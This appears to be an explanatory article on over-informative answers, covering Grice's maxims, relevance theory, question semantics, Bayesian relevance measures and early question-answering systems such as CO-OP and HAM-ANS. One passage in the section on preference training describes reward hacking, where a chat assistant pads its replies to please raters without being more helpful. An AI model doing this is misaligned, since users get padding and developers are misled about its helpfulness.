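# Over-informative answers in human conversation as a model for chat assistant elaboration

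## What an over-informative answer is

An over-informative answer gives more information than the wording of the question calls for. Suppose a hotel bar serves only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" The bartender can say "No", "No, but we have iced coffee", or "No, we have iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay." All three replies are true and answer the question, but the first sounds curt, while the second sounds like ordinary good service. In the third, the mention of Chardonnay is a little odd, because someone who wants iced tea probably doesn't want wine instead.

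In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) tested people and language models on this situation and similar ones. They call the iced coffee the competitor option, meaning the available alternative that best serves the questioner's purpose when the requested item is missing. A reply that lists every available option is an exhaustive answer. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) reports that 52% of the replies people typed named only the competitor, as the good bartender does, while 20% named no alternative and 10% listed every option.

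### The literal answer as a baseline

"Do you have iced tea?" is a polar question, meaning that its literal answer is yes or no. In the *Introduction* to a volume on replies to such questions, Bolden, Heritage and Sorjonen (2023) write that the questioner puts forward a possible state of affairs and the answerer must at least affirm or deny it. In a comparison of ten languages that they review, most questions were polar in nine of the languages, including 70% in American English.

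The literal answer is the least information that settles the question as worded. The logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel similarly wrote that an answer "completely, but just completely, answers the question" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*).

Formal semantics makes this precise enough to count with. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, treat a question as a partition of the set of all possible states of the world. A partition divides the set into cells that do not overlap and together cover everything. Each cell is one possible answer. A polar question makes two cells, one for the states where the answer is yes and one for the states where it is no.

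For the bar, suppose that only four drinks matter and that each is either in stock or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible states. The customer's question divides these into two cells, one with the eight states that include iced tea and one with the eight that don't. "No" identifies the whole cell without iced tea. "No, but we have iced coffee" leaves four of those eight states, since the soda and the Chardonnay may or may not be in stock. The exhaustive answer leaves one. In *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2*, Potts (2007) defines a full answer as one that identifies a single cell, a partial answer as one that overlaps more than one cell, and an over-answer as one that identifies a proper subset of a cell. An over-informative answer therefore settles the question and narrows the possibilities further, which is not necessarily a fault.

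Groenendijk and Stokhof do rank over-informative answers, however. If a stronger answer brings the questioner no closer to settling the question than a weaker one, which rules out fewer states, they count the weaker one as less over-informative and therefore better. This is in the spirit of the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that a speaker should say as much as is required and no more. The ranking puts "no" above "no, but we have iced coffee", which is hard to accept as a judgment of how a bartender should answer. Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins, in *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, call the minimal reply "intuitively unsatisfying". In an example from Potts, the extra information is close to obligatory: "Is Ali in room 443?" "No, she's in room 434." The partition shows how far a reply goes beyond the question, but it contains nothing about why anyone asked,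 so it is a poor guide to whether the reply should have gone that far.

How much a reply tells the questioner also depends on what she already knows. Groenendijk and Stokhof apply their definitions to the states the questioner still considers possible, which may be far fewer than all possible states. If the customer has just read "iced coffee" on the board behind the bar, the bartender's offer may work as a suggestion, but it adds no information to "no" because it rules out nothing she still thought possible.

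### Expected and added moves

People often mean more than they literally say, so a baseline that rests on the words alone will misclassify some ordinary replies. In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), the psychologist Herbert Clark instead sorted the parts of a reply by whether they respond to something the questioner meant. "Can you tell me the time?" is literally a question about ability and indirectly a request for the time. If someone replies "Yes, I can. It's six. We'd better hurry," Clark treats "yes, I can" and "it's six" as expected moves, because the first deals with the question and the second with the request. "We'd better hurry" deals with neither, so it is an added move.

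If someone asks "Can you tell me the time?", "yes" answers the question as worded, so "it's six" is already over-informative by that standard. But a passer-by who says "yes" and walks on is being unhelpful or has misunderstood. Clark's rule is that an expected response must contain at least the move that responds to the last meaning in the chain, here the request. "Yes, I can" is therefore not enough, while "it's six" is enough by itself because giving the time also shows that the speaker can give it.

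The two tests also give different results for less formulaic questions. Clark, who had a caller telephone 950 merchants to test the account, reports one call in which "Do you close before seven tonight?" got the reply "Uh, no. We're open until nine o'clock." The closing time goes beyond yes or no, but it is an expected move if the caller was indirectly asking when the shop closes. In Clark's model, the merchant can only estimate how likely it is that she was. Whether a move counts as expected or added therefore depends on a guess about the questioner's intention, whereas anyone can work out the literal answer from the wording.

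The iced coffee is most naturally read as an added move. Clark notes that "Do you have a match?" is a conventional way to ask for a match, and by the same convention the customer has probably ordered an iced tea as well as asking about it. "No" responds to both the question and the order. She did not ask for iced coffee or hint at it, but mentioning it is relevant because it fits the purpose behind her order, presumably to get a cold drink without alcohol.

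The definition of an added move doesn't depend on that purpose, so it covers useless additions as well as useful ones. In another of Clark's examples, the speaker says "I just got my watch fixed" before "it's six". This remark belongs to the same class as "we'd better hurry", although only the warning is likely to help someone with a train to catch. Added text is padding if it serves no purpose the questioner is likely to have. Distinguishing padding from help therefore requires a theory of purposes, which neither the partition nor Clark's classification provides.

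### Indirect, over-specified and wordy replies

An over-informative answer is easy to confuse with an indirect answer, which leaves the questioner to infer the yes or no. The bartender who says only "We have iced coffee" is answering indirectly. Taken literally, the reply is true in eight of the sixteen states, four with iced tea and four without, so it does not settle the question. The customer concludes that there is no iced tea because a cooperative bartender would have mentioned it. This is close to what Groenendijk and Stokhof call a pragmatic answer, a reply that leaves only one cell open once the questioner adds it to what she already believes.

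A reply can be both indirect and over-informative. In an example Potts discusses, one speaker asks whether fire is coming up through the roof yet, and the other replies, "We have a lot of hot embers blowing through." The listener fills in "No, but" and so gets both the literal answer and extra information. Potts remarks that a robotic "no" would be terrible there. This inference depends on trust, though. In another of his examples, a man who has pocketed a friend's wallet is asked, "Do you know where it is?" and replies, "I saw it on the kitchen table earlier." The friend takes this as "no" plus a helpful lead, although the thief has not said "no" and what he did say may well be true.

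Over-specification means describing a thing in more detail than the listener needs to identify it. Someone who asks for "the big red cup" when there is only one cup on the table has over-specified it, since "the cup" would have been enough. The adjectives describe something the listener can already see. The iced coffee is different because the customer may not have known about it, and learning of it may change what she orders.

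Word count is at best a rough guide to how much information an answer adds. "No, I'm afraid that at the present time we do not have any iced tea" leaves the same eight states possible as "no". The longer reply may be kinder, but the customer learns nothing more about the stock. In the partition theory the two replies are the same answer, and Groenendijk and Stokhof say in a note that they need a further rule, about manner of expression, to choose between sentences that express the same proposition. "No, just iced coffee" is only four words long, but it is over-informative.

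### Requests with no literal answer

All of this works because the wording of a polar question fixes the boundary between its two cells. Other questions are less precise. "Where are you from?" can be about a planet, a country or a city, as Potts points out, and "Russia" is a full answer on one of these readings and a partial answer on another. "Explain inflation" is even less precise, because its wording doesn't determine where a complete explanation ends and the extras begin. One sentence about a general rise in prices complies with the request, and so does a page on wages, money and expectations.

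Theories of questions offer limited help in defining an over-informative answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no single everyday notion of an answer for a theory to capture, and theorists disagree about which replies count as answers even to "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" One recent approach, inquisitive semantics, counts a response as an answer if it resolves the issue the question raises. Any more informative response also resolves the issue, so this definition sets a minimum amount of information but no maximum. For a request like "explain inflation", even the minimum is uncertain.

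The most demanding question possible is one that Groenendijk and Stokhof phrase as "What is the world like?", because each of its cells contains a single state. No consistent answer to it could be over-informative, since a cell with one state cannot be narrowed further. A request to explain something demands less than this question and more than a polar question, but its wording does not show how much.

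We can call part of an explanation extra only if we know the minimum that would have been enough. Sometimes the questioner sets that minimum, as in "explain inflation in two sentences". Otherwise the answerer has to guess what the explanation is for. A pupil who needs a definition for homework and a couple deciding whether to fix their mortgage rate could both type "explain inflation", but a paragraph on interest rates would be padding for the pupil, while the couple would need it most.

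### Chat assistants and preference training

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that replies in conversation to whatever its user types. It is built on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Predicting text well is not enough to make a model answer well, so developers train it further. In preference training, raters, who may be people or other models, compare alternative replies to the same message, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of reply the raters prefer. Often a separate reward model is trained to imitate the raters' choices and score new replies. The assistant's elaboration, meaning what it adds to a plain "no", therefore depends partly on what raters have preferred.

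Reward hacking happens when a model scores well on the training measure without doing what its developers wanted to measure, which here is helpfulness. If raters lean towards replies that look thorough, a model can earn a higher score by listing everything the bar stocks, even though telling the customer about the iced coffee would have been more helpful.

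## Grice's maxim of quantity and whether it forbids saying too much

Distinguishing padding from help requires a theory of what a conversation is for, and the philosopher Paul Grice based his account of conversation on one. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he observed that people talking to each other usually share a purpose, or at least a direction they both accept. His cooperative principle is that speakers should contribute what this purpose requires at each stage of the conversation.

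Grice divided his cooperative principle into four groups of rules, which he called maxims. Under the maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant." The maxim of manner covers how people put things, including being clear, orderly and brief. The maxim of quantity has two halves. Speakers should be "as informative as is required (for the current purposes of the exchange)", and they should not be more informative than that.

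A long-winded "no" therefore violates the maxim of manner. Offering iced coffee adds information, so whether it is too much falls under the maxim of quantity.

### What the purpose requires

Grice compares conversation to mending a car. Someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six, and the job determines the number. Suppose the mechanic holds up a panel with four empty holes and says, "Have you got a screw there?" A helper who passes him four gives him more screws than he mentioned, but only as many as he needs.

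The reply "No, but we have iced coffee" gives a customer more than the literal answer to her question, but it can still obey both halves of the maxim. If she wants a cold drink, a bare "no" breaks the maxim because it is less informative than her purpose requires. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." Grice finds no violation, provided the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell. If the driver had asked "Do you have any petrol?", the reply "No, but there's a garage round the corner" would have been over-informative, but hardly anyone would call it excessive.

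Grice admits that he worded the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information as effectively as possible. He calls this too narrow, since people also talk to influence what others do. This matters here because customers who ask what a bar stocks usually want to order something.

### Grice's doubts about the rule against excess

Grice calls the second half of the maxim "disputable" immediately after stating it. He gives one reason to doubt it, then two replies in its defence, then a second reason for doubt.

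Grice suggests that saying too much might not be a breach of cooperation, since it may only waste time. Suppose a passenger asks, "Does this train stop at York?" and the guard says, "Yes, and at Darlington and Durham." If she is going to York, the other stops take her a second or two to hear and do no other harm. Grice's suggestion seems right for two station names, but less so for twenty, or for a passenger boarding as the train starts to move.

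In defence of the rule, Grice says that extra information can confuse people by raising side issues. Suppose someone asks, "Is the meeting at three?" and a colleague replies, "Yes, though Priya wanted four." She has her answer, but now she may wonder whether Priya is coming, or whether someone is about to move the meeting. Although the addition is true and on the subject, she may spend longer thinking about it than about the answer she wanted.

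Grice's other defence is that hearers may read a point into the extra information that the speaker didn't intend. This is part of his theory of implicature, his word for what a speaker conveys without saying it. A hearer works out an implicature by asking what the speaker must think if he is being cooperative. In Grice's best-known example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues "and he hasn't been to prison yet". Nobody had suggested prison, so the remark conveys that the friend might be tempted to steal. An innocent addition can have the same effect. If a diner asks whether the fish is fresh and the waiter says, "Yes, and nobody has been ill today," the diner will probably suspect that someone was ill yesterday.

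Even reassurance can raise doubts when it says too much. Grice imagines a speaker who, when asked whether something is true, says that it is, adds that it is certain, and gives the evidence. For example, someone asked "Did you lock the door?" might reply, "Yes, I'm absolutely certain, I remember turning the key and trying the handle." If the questioner thinks the speaker is just rambling, she may begin to doubt that he is as certain as he says. If she thinks he added the detail deliberately, she may conclude that the matter is open to dispute. Experimenters have since tested how hearers interpret unrequested detail, but Grice's argument depends only on these reactions being possible.

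Grice's remaining doubt is whether a maxim against saying too much is needed, since the maxim of relation may already exclude the excess. The maxim of relation plainly excludes some additions, such as a remark about the weather on Mars in reply to a question about a train. It is harder to apply when a visitor asks, "Is there a hotel near the station?" and receives forty names and addresses. Each name is relevant to finding a bed, but the list is still too long. A defender could plausibly say that the later names stop being relevant because the first few have already given her enough to choose from, but this makes relevance a matter of degree that depends on what the speaker has said so far. Grice had no such account of relevance. He says that the maxim conceals questions about kinds of relevance that he finds "exceedingly difficult".

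Grice does not firmly prohibit saying too much. He remarks that a long-winded speaker generally deserves milder criticism than someone who says what he believes to be false. The strongest reason to keep a rule against saying too much is that a true and relevant addition can mislead people, though even in that case Grice thinks the maxim of relation might explain the implicature.

### Horn's two principles

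According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature, the linguist Laurence Horn later kept Grice's maxim of quality and replaced the other three with two principles. The Q-principle is "Say as much as you can", and the R-principle is "Say no more than you must". Each applies only as far as the other allows, and the Q-principle is also subject to quality.

Under the R-principle, a speaker need not state what the hearer will infer anyway. People who hear "He broke a finger" assume the finger was his own, so adding this would be excess. The Q-principle covers the opposite pattern. People who hear "He entered a house" assume the house was not his own, because otherwise the speaker would have said "his house".

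The R-principle clearly rules out one kind of padding. If the bartender says "No, but we have iced coffee, which you could order instead," the last five words break the principle because the customer would have worked them out. Whether he should mention the iced coffee at all depends on what he "must" say. He should stop at "no" if he must only settle the question, but mention the coffee if he must help her get a drink. "Must" depends on the purpose just as much as Grice's "required" did.

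The two principles also conflict. A bartender would recite the whole menu if he said as much as he could, but would only say "no" if he said as little as possible. Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone, two of the critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest reading the principles as simultaneous equations that limit the possible implicatures without determining them. The entry notes that some simultaneous equations have no solution. Others rank the principles in a fixed order. Stephen Levinson puts the Q-principle first, while Yan Huang generally puts the R-principle first. Wayne Davis objects that either order makes some of the standard examples hard to explain. A fixed order would also be too crude for deciding how much to add to an answer, because customers sometimes want to hear the whole menu.

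### Effects against effort

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson replaced all of Grice's maxims with a single notion of relevance. In *Relevance theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) define information as more relevant to a person, other things being equal, the greater its positive cognitive effects and the less effort it takes to process. Positive cognitive effects are improvements in knowledge. A typical one is a true conclusion that the hearer can draw from the new information together with what she already believes, but from neither alone.

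In one of their examples, a doctor can tell a patient "You are ill", "You have the flu" or "You have the flu or 29 is the square root of 843." "You have the flu" is more relevant than "You are ill" because it is just as easy to process and more follows from it. The third sentence has the same effects as the second, since 29 squared is 841, but the patient has to do arithmetic to get them.

On this view, extra information is a fault only if its effects don't justify the added effort of processing it. "But we have iced coffee" is short and lets the customer conclude that she can still have what she came for. Mentioning the Chardonnay adds a little effort and probably changes nothing for her. This view describes the bar example better than Grice's or Horn's because it gives a reason for treating the two drinks differently.

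Dividing effects by effort would not work as a rule for speakers, though, because a bare "no" might well have the best ratio, as it conveys so much in one syllable. Sperber and Wilson instead propose that every utterance carries a presumption of optimal relevance, meaning that it is relevant enough to be worth processing and is the most relevant one compatible with the speaker's abilities and preferences. A bartender who knows about the iced coffee and doesn't mind mentioning it should therefore do so. One who would rather not talk may stop at "no", so an unhelpful answer is also consistent with the theory.

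The more serious difficulty is measuring relevance. Anything with one true implication has infinitely many, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and there is no agreed unit of mental effort. Sperber and Wilson reply that they never meant relevance to be measurable, and that their definition describes only the kind of assessment the mind makes. That is a fair defence of a theory of the mind, but it means that although we can use the theory to rank the doctor's three sentences, we can't use it to decide whether the fourth hotel on a list is worth reading.

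### The question under discussion

A more formal tradition defines relevance in relation to the question under discussion, which is the question the people talking are currently trying to settle, whether or not anyone has asked it aloud. In linguist Craige Roberts's influential version, a statement is relevant if it rules out at least one possible answer to that question. "Jane or Lucy, but not Steve" is relevant to "Who ate the cookies?" even though it doesn't fully answer the question.

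*Non-resolving responses to polar questions* (Agha and Warstadt, 2020) showed that this definition fails for yes-or-no questions. Ruling out one answer leaves only the other, so a relevant reply would always have to settle the question. Yet if someone asks whether the picnic is cancelled, "If it rains" is a good reply. It rules out neither answer, because it leaves open whether it will rain and what will happen if it doesn't.

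Agha and Warstadt fix this by counting a reply as relevant if either the reply or its denial rules out a possible answer. Suppose the question is whether the picnic is cancelled. "It's cancelled if it rains" is false only if it rains and the picnic goes ahead, in which case the answer is "no". The denial therefore rules out "yes", which makes the reply relevant. The reply itself removes some of the "no" possibilities and none of the "yes" ones.

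Neither definition limits excess. Agha and Warstadt give the example of answering "Did Jane go to Lollapalooza?" (a music festival) with "Yes, and there's life on Mars." The whole reply rules out "no", so it passes. To exclude it, they add a condition based on the stack of larger questions behind the current one. A reply must give an exact answer, complete or partial, to one of the questions on this stack, without ruling out only part of any possible answer to that question. None of these questions is about life on Mars, so the extra clause makes the reply fail.

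In the bar example, whether a reply meets the condition depends on the larger question. If that question is "Which cold soft drinks do you have?", then "No, but we have iced coffee" is an exact partial answer to it. A reply that also mentions the Chardonnay is not, because the wine is irrelevant to which soft drinks the bar has. If the larger question is "What drinks do you have?", both replies meet the condition. This is progress, because we can now judge whether a reply says too much by judging which larger question the customer has in mind, but the theory doesn't identify that question. It also has to keep "What is the world like?" off the stack, since every statement is an exact partial answer to that.

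### Measuring degrees of relevance

These definitions also make relevance all or nothing. Under them, "If I win the lottery" is as relevant to "Can I have a pony?" as "If it rains" is to the question about the picnic, although it tells the child much less. In *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse*, Warstadt and Agha (2022) tried to find a measure of relevance that comes in degrees.

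The study used 150 short dialogues, built from ten yes-or-no questions, each with three possible contexts and five possible answers. In one scenario, a burglar asks an accomplice, "Is there anyone inside the house?" The accomplice may reply that the whole family is at home, that he heard voices, that a light is on, or that there are two entrances, which doesn't help answer the question. Some participants estimated the probability of "yes" before seeing the answer, others estimated it afterwards, and others rated how helpful the answer was.

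One candidate measure was entropy reduction, which is how much a reply lowers uncertainty. Entropy measures that uncertainty as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. For a polar question, it is 1 bit when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. The other candidate was Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the reply moves the probabilities. It is calculated as Σ q log₂(q/p), where p and q are the probabilities of each possible answer before and after the reply. A later study added the Bayes factor, the number by which the reply multiplies the odds of "yes". The table shows all three for some changes of belief.

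| Probability of "yes", before and after | Entropy reduction | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 9 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.39 bits | 0.10 bits | 11 |
| 80% to 20% | 0 bits | 1.20 bits | 1/16 |

A reply that lowers someone's probability of "yes" from 80% to 20% reverses her opinion, but entropy reduction is zero because she is exactly as unsure as before. Warstadt and Agha therefore expected Kullback-Leibler divergence to do better, but its rank correlation with the helpfulness ratings was 0.37, only slightly above the 0.34 for entropy reduction. The correlation was 0.54 for the difference between the probabilities before and after the reply, and 0.57 for the final probability of "yes" alone. That last figure is partly due to the study's design, since all the answers either favoured "yes" or were neutral.

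People found it very helpful to have a suspicion confirmed, even when their estimate barely changed. They also rated "If there are two cars in the driveway, then someone is home" at 0.89 out of 1, although the average estimate rose only from 30% to 44%. That answer gave the burglar a way to find out whether anyone was home. The ratings covered the whole scale, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that treats answers as either relevant or irrelevant.

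Warstadt, Agha and Franke (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance*, repeated the test with negative answers as well and analysed data from 220 people. This time each person gave both probabilities and the relevance rating, and also reported how committed they were to each probability, because an answer can make someone surer of an estimate without changing it. The Bayes factor predicted the ratings much better than any other single measure, and adding the changes in commitment improved the prediction further. This may be because the Bayes factor can be large even when an answer confirms what someone already believed. Going from 90% to 99%, for example, is a small step in probability but multiplies the odds by 11 (see the table).

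The Bayes factor's lead depends on the analysis, however. When Warstadt and colleagues averaged the ratings for each dialogue, the Bayes factor and the absolute change in entropy both had a correlation of 0.89 with relevance. In a follow-up, 151 people rated relevance without first estimating any probabilities, and both correlations fell to 0.77. Thinking about their own beliefs seems to bring people's judgments of relevance closer to these measures.

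A larger limitation for studying over-informative answers is that the experiments tested answers ranging from useless to complete, but none that added something extra to a complete answer. The measures could not have detected such an addition either. "No" and "No, but we have iced coffee" both leave the customer certain that there is no iced tea, so they score the same. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge this with an example of a shopper who has $5 to spend and asks whether a bottle of Jim Beam costs more than that. "Yes, but a fifth of Wild Turkey is $4.99" changes her beliefs about Jim Beam exactly as much as "yes" does, but is much more useful to her.

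### Whose purpose, and how much is enough

Grice's principle refers to an "accepted" purpose, but people in a conversation can share an immediate aim and little else. Grice notes that two people mending a car together may each hope to drive off and leave the other stranded. The bartender and the customer both want her to buy a drink, but the bartender may also want to sell her the Chardonnay, at three times the price. Mentioning the wine would serve his purpose and not hers. The word "accepted" suggests that his private purpose can't justify mentioning it, but Grice doesn't say how to separate the shared part of a purpose from the rest.

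Grice says that people often give information, as they give money, without knowing how the recipient will use it. He suggests that a speaker should include a detail if it would probably let the hearer answer a wide range of further questions herself. Someone who mentions finding a hole in a roof, for example, should make clear whether it was his own roof, because so much else depends on that. This is the nearest Grice comes to a rule for adding details, and it works even when the speaker doesn't know the hearer's purpose. But the less the speaker knows about the hearer, the more details seem to qualify, so a great many seem to qualify when a stranger types "explain inflation" to a chat assistant.

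How much information the maxim requires is just as uncertain. When someone says "Some athletes smoke", people infer that not all do, because a cooperative speaker would otherwise have said "all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, by the same reasoning, they should infer that "13% of athletes smoke" is false, since that too would have been more informative. Nobody makes that inference. Hearers evidently don't expect every relevant detail, but the maxim doesn't explain which ones they do expect.

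The mechanic's helper can tell how many screws are needed by counting the holes in the panel. To judge how much information is needed, an answerer would have to know what the questioner is choosing between and how much each detail would improve her choice. Decision theory offers a way to calculate that improvement, but Warstadt and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it requires someone to specify the questioner's possible actions and put a value on each outcome.

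## How early question-answering systems decided what to add

A program that answers questions has to stop at a definite point, even if a theory of conversation can leave the word "required" vague. From the 1970s, researchers built systems that let people question a database or consult an automated adviser by typing ordinary sentences. Paris explains in *Towards More Graceful Interaction* (1985) that many people needed facts from databases but found the formal query languages tedious to learn. Once they could type in their own language, they also expected the machine to answer as helpfully as a person would.

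The builders of these systems looked for situations in which the literal answer is inadequate and wrote rules for recognising them, rather than calculating how much each detail was worth to the questioner. Their work gives four reasons to add something: to correct a false assumption behind the question, to remove an obstacle to the questioner's plan, to supply a detail she would predictably ask for next, and to stop her drawing a false conclusion from a true answer.

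### Correcting a false assumption

Kaplan, in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), imagines someone questioning a university database. She asks which students got an F in CIS500 in spring 1977, and the system replies "Nil." She asks whether anyone failed, and it replies "No." She asks how many people passed, and it replies "Zero." She learns that the university didn't offer the course that term only when she asks whether it did. Every reply is true, but Kaplan calls this kind of answering "stonewalling".

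Such replies can mislead as well as waste time. As Joshi, Webber and Weischedel point out in *Preventing False Inferences* (1984), someone who hears that no French students failed a difficult course may conclude that French students are rather good at the subject, when there aren't any French students.

Kaplan's remedy builds on the observation that people don't normally ask a question if they think it has only one possible answer. Someone who asks "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" shows that she doesn't believe Sandy never took them. If she did, she would already know that the answer was no. Kaplan calls "Sandy took the prelims" a presumption of the question, meaning a statement that follows from every direct answer but one. In this case, it follows from "yes" but not from "no".

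Kaplan's program, CO-OP, works out some of these presumptions from the wording alone. For the question "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?", it goes through these steps:

1. It turns the question into a chain of four linked sets: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics.
2. It searches the database for students who satisfy the whole chain. If it finds any, it lists them with their courses and stops.
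3. If it finds none, it tests every shorter unbroken piece of the chain. There are nine of these: four single sets, three pairs (such as "Linguistics courses") and two runs of three (such as "Fs in Linguistics courses").
4. It reports the smallest piece that turns out to be empty.

If a user asks which students got an F in linguistics and the university has no linguistics courses, CO-OP replies, "I don't know of any linguistics courses." This answer is over-informative because it implies that no student got an F and also rules out everyone having passed. It is hardly longer than "none", and CO-OP needs no extra tests when the first search succeeds.

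Kaplan demonstrates CO-OP on a working database at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. In one example, a hypothetical head of a computer science department is looking for research money and asks, "Who sponsors active projects in mass storage?" CO-OP replies that it doesn't know of any projects in mass storage, so the department head can stop looking for their sponsors.

Later the professor asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods. It sponsors nothing, but this time CO-OP detects no false assumption, so it drops "in numerical methods" from the question and offers a list of everything NASA Headquarters sponsors. This resembles a bartender's offer of iced coffee to someone who asked for iced tea, but dropping a condition doesn't single out the competitor option. If CO-OP handled the customer's question the same way, it would drop "iced tea" and list everything the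 bar sells, including the Chardonnay.

One reply in the demonstration contains padding. The professor sees from a list that area 6 is data processing, then asks who sponsors projects in area 6. CO-OP names the sponsors and their projects, which may well be useful, but it also repeats the area's name because it keeps no record of having just given it.

CO-OP's corrections are reliable only if its database is complete. Finin, Joshi and Webber (1986) note in *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts* that it treats whatever it can't find as non-existent. It also can't distinguish something that happens not to exist from something that couldn't. If someone asks which graduate students have taught CIS531, a system by Eric Mays can reply that only faculty can teach it because it is a graduate course. This tells the questioner that there is no point in asking again next year, but the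 system needs someone to enter the rule about who may teach which courses.

### Removing an obstacle to a plan

CO-OP tests what the questioner believes, but it contains no representation of what she is trying to do. Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), describe a program that does. It plays a clerk at a railway station's information booth. When a traveller asks, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?", the clerk should reply, "Yes, at 3:15." The program reaches this reply by working backwards from the question to the plan that produced it:

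1. Taken literally, the traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
2. People who ask whether something is true often want it to be true, so she probably wants the clerk to know the time.
3. The clerk must know the time before he can tell her, so she probably wants him to tell her.
4. If he tells her, she will know the time, so that is probably what she wants.

The program then looks for obstacles, which are goals in the plan that the traveller can't easily achieve without help. Here, she may not know whether the clerk has the information, so the answer includes "yes". She also doesn't know the time, so it includes "at 3:15".

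Each step in this chain is plausible but not certain. Someone who asks whether something is true may be hoping that it's false, so the program has to consider both possibilities. It ranks the candidate plans with rules of thumb. One rule counts against any plan in which a person acts to bring about something she believes is already true. For example, if the traveller knows that clerks have timetables, she is probably not asking just to find out whether this one does.

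The same words can come from a different plan. Allen and Perrault imagine a parent who, leaving a child at the station, asks, "Do you know when the train leaves?" The parent wants a yes or no as reassurance, and "Yes, at 3:15" would slightly miss the point. A procedure that looks only at the wording, as CO-OP's does, could not distinguish this parent from a traveller who wants the departure time.

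Allen and Perrault also separate two ways in which "at 3:15" can be helpful. The traveller may have intended the clerk to work out that she wanted the time, in which case she was asking for it indirectly, and giving it is what Herbert Clark calls an expected move. Or she may have expected only a yes or no, and the clerk worked out the rest himself, which makes the time an added move. The difference matters when the clerk can't give the time. If she asked for it indirectly, he owes her an explanation, but if she only asked whether he knew, he can just answer the question.

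Plan inference can justify going further than this. *Living Up to Expectations*, by Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, describes Allen's system as handling requests for both schedule and track information, and as an example of an expert volunteering what a task requires. A traveller who asks only when her train leaves will also have to find it. If she doesn't know which track it leaves from, that is another obstacle, so the clerk has a reason to add the track number. He has no such reason to add the number of carriages, which she doesn't need to know to catch the train. Choosing what to add by looking for obstacles is therefore more selective than choosing by topic, since the number of carriages is as much about the train as the track number is.

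The method can go wrong when the plan is mistaken. According to Finin and colleagues, inference procedures such as Allen's consider only valid plans, whereas people often ask questions based on plans that won't work. Cheikes and Webber (1989), in *Elements of a Computational Model of Cooperative Response Generation*, give the example of someone who reports that a laser printer is down and asks for Ira's office phone number. The number would be a correct and complete answer, but Ira isn't in his office. A better reply would say so and give the extension of Dawn, who may be able to fix the printer or can page Ira. To produce this reply, the answerer has to identify the plan, notice that it will fail and find a better one.

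### Filling in predictable detail

An answerer often knows almost nothing about the questioner's plans, yet some additions seem more natural than others. If someone asks, "Are you going to travel this summer?", "Yes, to Sicily" is the ordinary reply. "Yes, by plane" and "Yes, with an old school friend" sound odd unless the earlier conversation made them relevant. Marburger and Wahlster tried to explain this difference for verbs of motion in *Case Role Filling as a Side Effect of Visual Search* (1983), using a German-language system called HAM-ANS.

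In one of its applications, HAM-ANS answers questions about traffic at a street junction in Hamburg. The caller knows the junction but can't see it. The system works from 14 seconds of television pictures, reduced to 72 snapshots that record where each vehicle and pedestrian is. When the caller asks, "Did the bus turn off?", it should reply, "Yes, from Hartungstreet onto Schlueterstreet."

Like many systems of the time, HAM-ANS stores each verb with a set of slots for the roles in the event it describes, such as who moved, where from, where to and by what means. The caller's question fills only the slot for who moved. To check whether the bus turned off, the program traces the bus's path through the snapshots and looks for a change of direction from one street to another. It has to find both streets to confirm the turn, and doing so fills the slots for where from and where to, which supply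 the extra detail in its answer.

Marburger and Wahlster make this a rule that the answerer adds the details it had to find to check that the movement took place. For "Which vehicle stopped?", the system has to find where the movement ended, so "The bus, on Hartungstreet" is the natural reply. It leaves out the driver's braking, or a taxi that turned off with the bus, because it doesn't need those details to check the movement. The caller also knows that anyone who saw the bus turn must have seen which way it went, so she doesn't bother to ask.

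The rule is clever because it doesn't require knowing why the caller is asking. But it relies on what the answerer needs to look up also being what the caller wants to hear, as it is with a turning bus. If the caller is waiting for a friend who was following in a taxi, the taxi is the detail that matters to her. Marburger and Wahlster accept that information about a particular caller can change the best addition, and offer their rule only for cases where the system has no such information.

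*Over-Answering Yes-No Questions* (Wahlster, Marburger and colleagues, 1983) describes two other ways HAM-ANS anticipates follow-up questions. It can give a more exact number than the caller asked about. When asked whether one of the cars is blue, for example, it replies that two of them are "kind of blue". It can also answer each half of a double question separately. When asked whether a yellow car and a green station wagon turned off first, it says no, then explains that the yellow car did turn off but the station wagon wasn't the first to.

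Since a system like this could go on adding details, Wahlster and colleagues made it weigh informativeness explicitly against simplicity. The rule about checking a movement already excludes much information, including the taxi. Another part of the program then shortens the wording. Hoeppner, Christaller and colleagues explain in *Beyond Domain-Independence* that it compares the full reply with the question and picks out the parts that are new or that the caller asked about. It then checks whether its own language-understanding component could reconstruct the rest from possible short versions. A caller who asks whether a station wagon drove off therefore hears "Yes, one on Schlueterstreet". The reply doesn't repeat "drove off", but she loses no information because she can supply those words herself.

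The system's additions were not always informative. When a caller asked whether a young man and an old woman were walking down Schlueterstreet, it replied, "Yes. An old woman and a young man." The second sentence only names the same two people in a different order.

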